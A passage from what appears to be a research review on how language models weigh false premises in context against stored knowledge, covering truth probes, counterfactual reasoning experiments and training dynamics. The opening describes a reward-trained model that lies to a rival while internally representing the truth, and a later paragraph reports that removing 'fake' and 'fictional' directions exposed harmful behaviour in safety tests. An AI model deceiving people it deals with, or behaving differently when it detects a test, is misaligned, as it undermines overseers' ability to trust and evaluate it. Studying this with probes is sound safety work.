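A model can still represent the truth internally when a probe's score is reversed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed this with a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but lie to a rival. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward lied to the rival every time. Jayabahu scored probes by how well they ranked the two values, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is exactly reversed. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while one trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations.

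With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so the first probe could have learned to track either one. The second probe had to track the true value, but it may only have found a copy of the number stated in the prompt. A stored fact such as Poland's capital has no such copy. The second probe of Lampinen and colleagues separates truth from the expected answer for opposite day, but the two could still differ in other ways during a long role-play.

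A score on the "true" side can be just as misleading. Slocum and colleagues found that standard truth probes usually classified false facts from a persuasive prompt as true and the real facts as false, yet the prompted model often gave up those false facts under pressure. They also trained stricter probes on a mixture of implanted true and false facts in a smaller Llama model, and these probes could distinguish most of the false facts from the true ones.

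Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may represent a fact differently without disbelieving it, for example because the synthetic documents have an unusual style. They found that one of the stricter probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted facts a little like hypotheticals.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that a truth probe's output for a statement often changed when irrelevant sentences came before it. A small shift after a counterfactual premise is therefore weak evidence that the model has accepted the premise.

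### Unlikely, impossible and inconceivable events

False premises also differ in how far they depart from reality. London could have been Poland's capital, but nobody could chill a drink with fire. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied whether models represent such distinctions, using four categories of event:

- probable, such as chilling a drink with ice
- improbable, such as chilling it with snow
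- impossible, such as chilling it with fire
- inconceivable, such as chilling it with yesterday

Researchers took pairs of sentences from two categories, such as improbable and impossible events, and computed the average difference in activations at the final full stop, the same way a steering vector is computed. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along this direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked as well as or better than comparing the sentences' probabilities, including on pairs designed to be misleading. During training, OLMo-2 7B first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then impossible events from probable ones, and later improbable events from impossible ones.

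The directions also predicted people's judgements. For example, 5% of people classified cleaning a cloud as possible. A predictor based on Gemma-2-9B's directions estimated 9%, while one based on sentence probability estimated 57%.

A model could therefore follow a premise while representing it as impossible in the real world, and the falsity readout might not distinguish an impossible premise from a simple factual error. But Lepori and colleagues studied descriptions of events, not premises that a model had to reason from. Their evidence that these directions affect the model's output is also preliminary.

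### Does a sense of falsehood get in the way?

The original Qwen3-8B sometimes followed false facts even though its average falsity readout was high, so representing a fact as false probably does not always prevent a model from following it. Sutradhar and Roger did not compare the readout between responses that followed the fact and those that rejected it, which would be a more direct test.

After reinforcement learning, the model held on less often under push-back to facts with a higher readout. The rank correlation was −0.37, compared with 0.03 before reinforcement learning. The negative correlation fits the idea that a sense of falsehood weakens premise-following, but facts that are hard to accept for other reasons could produce the same pattern.

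Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer, then let the model continue. When they included a factual error, words such as "false" and "despite" often appeared in the lens, and the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. When they chose an option the model had earlier rejected as a matter of preference, "BUT" appeared strongly, yet the model argued for that option 88% of the time. The lens can therefore show a conflict that has no visible effect on the answer.

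Interventions provide better evidence that such signals can affect answers. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" could make a model show harmful behaviour it had not otherwise shown. Bertolazzi and colleagues could reverse models' verdicts about validity with a truth vector. They also found that, with the same kind of prompt, models whose truth and validity vectors were more alike had a stronger belief bias. Schouten and colleagues found that moving a premise's representation along a truth direction influenced how true the model represented the conclusion to be.

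These results make it likely that representing a premise as false can interfere with reasoning from it, at least in logic problems, but they don't show that this causes most failures. The value slot found by Steele and colleagues carried a colour in much the same way whether the colour was real or only believed, so a model may be able to use some stated values regardless of their truth. Researchers could test the Canada question directly by removing the directions for words such as "false" from the original Qwen3-8B and checking whether it followed the premise more often.

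Completely removing a model's sense that a premise is false could also do harm, because the model needs it to keep a hypothesis separate from its other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, compared with 11.6% for the prompt-conditioned model and 34.3% for models fine-tuned on a single false fact.

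## Small trained models and theory: how training sets the balance

Sutradhar and Roger made Qwen3-8B much more likely to accept false facts by training it on documents written as if such facts were true. Training data can therefore shift the balance between context and stored knowledge, but their experiment does not show how ordinary training produces that balance. Developers rarely publish their training text, and repeating a large training run with one change is very expensive. Researchers have instead trained small models on text they wrote themselves, changing one feature at a time. They have also worked out mathematically what very simple models should learn.

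### A graph with one changed fact

Factual training might have caused the failures of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on Yamin and colleagues' causal questions, so the team then studied counterfactual reasoning in small transformers without that training.

They started with a random graph in which each node is an entity and each arrow is a relation. Every entity and relation has its own token, which means nothing outside the graph. One arrow is a single-hop fact, such as "Eiffel Tower, city, Paris". Two arrows in a row give a two-hop fact, such as "Eiffel Tower, city, country, France". The query for a two-hop fact does not name the middle entity, Paris, so the model has to find it. Training had two stages:

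1. The model saw every single-hop fact and some of the two-hop facts, over and over, until it could deduce two-hop facts it had never seen.
2. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned it on two-hop queries that each followed a premise changing one arrow. These queries started from only 20% of the entities, because fine-tuning data is usually narrower than pretraining data.

The premise changed the first hop in a third of the examples, the second hop in another third, and an irrelevant arrow in the rest. The table shows one example of each, using place names instead of abstract tokens. The question is always which country the Eiffel Tower is in.

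| Premise | What the model has to do | Right answer | Answer if it copies from the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop: the Eiffel Tower is in Rome | Take Rome from the premise, then recall that Rome is in Italy | Italy | Rome |
| Second hop: Paris is in Italy | Recall that the tower is in Paris, then take Italy from the premise | Italy | Italy |
| Irrelevant: New York is in Canada | Ignore the premise and recall both facts | France | Canada |

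A model that always copied the entity in the premise would get all the second-hop questions right and almost none of the others, or about a third overall. The small models learned this shortcut first, so their accuracy on second-hop questions was high early in fine-tuning and fell as training continued. They never did well on questions with irrelevant premises.

This may be because the second-hop and irrelevant premises in the table both name a city that the query does not mention, and the model can tell them apart only by first recalling that the tower is in Paris.

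Fine-tuning alone did not cause the problem. In a control task that had no false premise and required the model to write out the intermediate steps of its answer, it reached 100% accuracy on new queries. Yamin and colleagues suspect that learning to override facts damages the stored ones. The poor results with irrelevant premises are consistent with that, but the model could also have kept the facts and copied anyway. Asking the fine-tuned model the same questions without a premise would distinguish between these explanations.

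Fine-tuning can succeed when a model only needs a new way to retrieve facts it has stored. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer model on eight kinds of facts about 256 subjects. The model then failed on prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", where it had to infer from the examples that the answer should be a country. After fine-tuning on such lists for half of the subjects, it could answer for the other half too. The prompts did not contradict any stored facts, so the task never required the model to ignore one.

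Yamin and colleagues got much better results by mixing counterfactual queries into the first stage of training. Accuracy then approached 100% even on the hardest of the three question types, so a small transformer can learn to override facts selectively. Marking the counterfactual queries with a special token sped up learning but was not necessary. Yamin and colleagues warn that such data can harm performance on factual tasks, although these models did well on questions with irrelevant premises, which require two stored facts to answer.

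### False statements that the text later corrects

Ordinary text also contains false statements, usually not marked as false. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025; not the group that studied syllogisms) tested how such errors affect a model. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented biographies of 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. During training, they checked whether the model could recall these details, whether it could use a passage about someone new, and which answer it gave when a passage contradicted what it had learned.

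When each document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to use a passage, so it always gave its stored answers. Kim and colleagues then wrote documents with two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. With these documents, the model learned first to use context and then to recall facts. But when the two conflicted, it consistently gave the passage's answer, even for facts it had stored with high confidence. Training had never penalised copying, because the two paragraphs about a person always agreed.

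Next, they replaced 1% of the details in the first paragraph with random ones and left the second paragraph correct. Early in training, the model still tended to answer from the context, but it shifted to its stored answers as its recall improved. Copying from the first paragraph could now be right at most about 99% of the time, so recall became more accurate than copying once it passed that level.

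As a side effect, by the end of training the model could use a passage to answer only 31.5% of questions about new people, apparently because it needed context so little that it lost the skill. Making some people much more common in the data than others largely prevented this loss, since the model still needed context for the rare ones. The table shows accuracy on questions about new people.

| Details replaced | All people equally common | Some people much more common |
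|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When some people appeared more often than others in the training data and 1% of details were replaced, the model came to prefer its stored answers for the most common 5% of people but kept following the context for the rarest 5%. Many models show a similar pattern with familiar and obscure countries. A model trained with uneven frequencies but no replaced details did not show this pattern, and mostly followed the context however confident its recall was.

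*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar order of learning on simpler tasks, such as predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. With a moderate variety of training tasks, small transformers first worked out each task from the context and later relied on memorised tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this shift to a trade-off in which memorising fits the training data better but takes longer to learn because it is a more complex solution. Their tasks do not involve contradicted facts, so the results help explain when the shift happens but not which answer a model gives when the context conflicts with stored knowledge.

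Yamin and colleagues and Kim and colleagues put false statements into pretraining, with opposite effects. In the biographies, the text after a false statement returned to the truth, so training rewarded the model for ignoring the error. In the graph, the correct answer followed from the false premise, so training rewarded the model for using it. The effect of false statements therefore seems to depend on what comes after them, not just on how common they are.

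### One attention head for two tasks

In their paper on ParaConflict, Li and colleagues also offer a theory of why a single attention head might serve both context and memory. They analyse a transformer with two layers and one head in each, trained on two tasks:

- **Factual recall.** A sequence contains a subject among filler words and ends with a query word, as in "old Poland in capital". The next word should be the stored answer, "Warsaw".
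- **Induction.** The query word appears twice, as in "blue capital river the capital". The next word should be whatever followed it the first time, "river".

A conflict arises when both patterns occur in one prompt, as in "capital river Poland capital". Li and colleagues show that one set of weights can solve both tasks perfectly. The first layer records at each word which word came before it. The head in the second layer then attends to two places. It attends to the word after the earlier "capital" with strength $C_1$ and copies it with strength $C_3$, and it attends to "Poland" with strength $C_2$ and converts it into "Warsaw" with strength $C_4$. In a prompt of $T$ words, the two logits are approximately

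$$\text{stated} = \frac{e^{C_1} C_3}{e^{C_1} + e^{C_2} + T - 2}, \qquad \text{stored} = \frac{e^{C_2} C_4}{e^{C_1} + e^{C_2} + T - 2}.$$

Both logits have the same denominator, so the model gives the stored answer if $e^{C_2}C_4$ is greater than $e^{C_1}C_3$. If $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1.5$, $C_3 = 1$, $C_4 = 2$ and $T = 10$, the head puts 37% of its attention on "river" and 23% on "Poland". The model still gives the stored answer, because the logit is 0.45 for "Warsaw" and 0.37 for "river". Raising $C_3$ to 1.5 increases the logit for "river" to 0.56, and the model then gives the stated answer.

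Li and colleagues also show how ordinary training could produce such a head. All the head's weights start at zero, so at first it attends equally to every word, and training can change only its output. It learns to convert each subject into its answer and each filler word into itself. After that, attending to the right word reduces the error, so the next training step strengthens attention to both subjects and filler words. Both tasks end with the same query word, so the head's weights become the sum of what each task needs.

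The proof relies on strong assumptions: the first layer is already trained, attention has no softmax, all word vectors are exactly perpendicular, and each fact appears once in the data. Because each fact appears once, the proof cannot show the effect of frequency, although Li and colleagues expect that more examples of a fact would strengthen the weights for it. The model also has no MLP layers, where language models usually store facts.

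The model has only one head that could either recall stored knowledge or use the context, so that head had to do both. A large model has hundreds of heads and could use separate ones. The theory shows that training can create a shared head, but the evidence that large models have them comes from experiments such as the group's own tests on Gemma-2b, where some heads switched between favoring stored knowledge and favoring the context when a passage replaced a sentence.

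The theory also gives a simple example of edits that interfere with each other. Both heads are needed for copying, so a search for context heads would select both. But if a researcher removes the first head, the second can no longer find the word to copy and only recalls facts. Removing the second head too then destroys the stored answer the researcher wanted. JuICE avoids this interference by running the model twice.

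### Instruction tuning first helps and then hurts

In Li and colleagues' model, the balance depends on strengths fixed by training. Further training can change these strengths, and Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that they may both rise and fall during a single run. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common datasets of instructions and responses, and regularly tested how often the models followed a context that contradicted their knowledge.

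Such training at first made models follow the context more, but the effect then partly or largely reversed. On the dataset TULU, the rate at which Llama-2 followed the context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. On passages about invented world events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The same pattern appeared when the model had to end a famous saying with the wrong word, for example by completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Telling the models to prioritize the context did not prevent the fall.

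This was not ordinary overfitting, because the peak often came well before the model had seen all the data once, and scores on standard benchmarks kept rising afterwards. Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations by removing examples from the training data:

- About 5% of the examples in Alpaca, one of the datasets, mentioned countries or capitals. Without them, the model still became less likely to accept a false capital, so the decline did not come from learning those facts better.
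- Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples came with a context. Training on those alone still led to a decline.
- They then removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context. This time, there was hardly any decline.

The last test suggests that models learn to rely on memory from examples where the context is redundant. A passage about Einstein playing the violin adds little to what the model has already stored, but the same passage about an unknown person called Emmy is essential for answering. The result was similar on SQuAD, a reading dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word, so even training on reading passages can lead a model to rely on memory if it has already stored the answers.

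Goyal and colleagues explain the timing with a one-layer transformer that reads a context word, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". Early in fine-tuning, the examples that need the context have the largest errors, so they influence training most and increase attention to the context. Once the model gets these right, most of the remaining error comes from redundant examples, where the subject predicts the answer better than the context does. Training then moves attention back to the subject. This makes the model more likely to answer "Bangkok" when later given the prompt "Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital". The proof covers only two training steps and assumes that redundant examples favour the subject. The filtering experiments are stronger evidence because they used a real language model.

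The theory suggests adding counterfactual examples to the training data, since the stored answer would be wrong for them. When Goyal and colleagues added passages with swapped names, equal to 10% of Alpaca, the model improved only on conflicts like those in the added passages. It followed altered biographies more often but did no better on altered sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%.

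*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) offers another explanation. It found that fine-tuned models become worse at using information from the user when the prompt is in chat format, and suggests that they learn to give less weight to the user's text. They could learn this because few examples in the three instruction datasets it examined depended on context. A shortage of such examples can't fully explain the results of Goyal and colleagues, because the decline also occurred when every example had a context. But they also tested their models in chat format, so both explanations may be partly right.

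### From small models to large ones

Kim and colleagues tested their account on saved versions of Pythia from different points in its training. As in their small model, Pythia learned to use context before it could recall facts well, and when the two conflicted, it shifted from relying on context to relying on memory. The shift was strongest in the largest models. This supports the account, but the evidence is only correlational, because nobody has trained a large model on the same text with and without its inconsistencies.

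They also compared Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B before and after instruction tuning on TULU.

| Model | Stored answers, before and after | Stated answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8% → 18.3% | 5.3% → 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 55.1% → 21.4% | 38.9% → 71.6% |

Goyal and colleagues used the same dataset and Pythia model but emphasised a decline. Both results can be right, because Kim and colleagues did not measure the models partway through tuning, so they would have missed an earlier peak. Even in the Llama-2 example, the final rate was slightly above the starting one. The sizes of the changes are harder to compare because the tests were different. Post-training had inconsistent effects across the 31 models Fouilhé and colleagues tested, so neither Goyal's nor Kim's study gives a general rule.

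The graph experiment's results apply less well to large language models. Its models applied the premise too widely, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 mostly failed to accept contradictory premises. Yamin and colleagues attribute this difference to the commercial models' factual training. The shortcut therefore can't explain the errors of GPT-4o and GPT-5, but it may explain why fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate with irrelevant premises. A real prompt also contains clues that the graph lacks, such as the word "if" and the meanings of the names.

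The graph is nevertheless the only one of these training experiments that requires a model to combine a false premise with a stored fact. The biographies and most of the tests by Goyal and colleagues test repetition. A model that learned from inconsistent text to rely less on the context might also become worse at reasoning from a premise, or it might learn to distinguish errors from premises. One could test this by training a model on a graph where some false statements are errors that the text later corrects and others are premises that the model must use in its answer.
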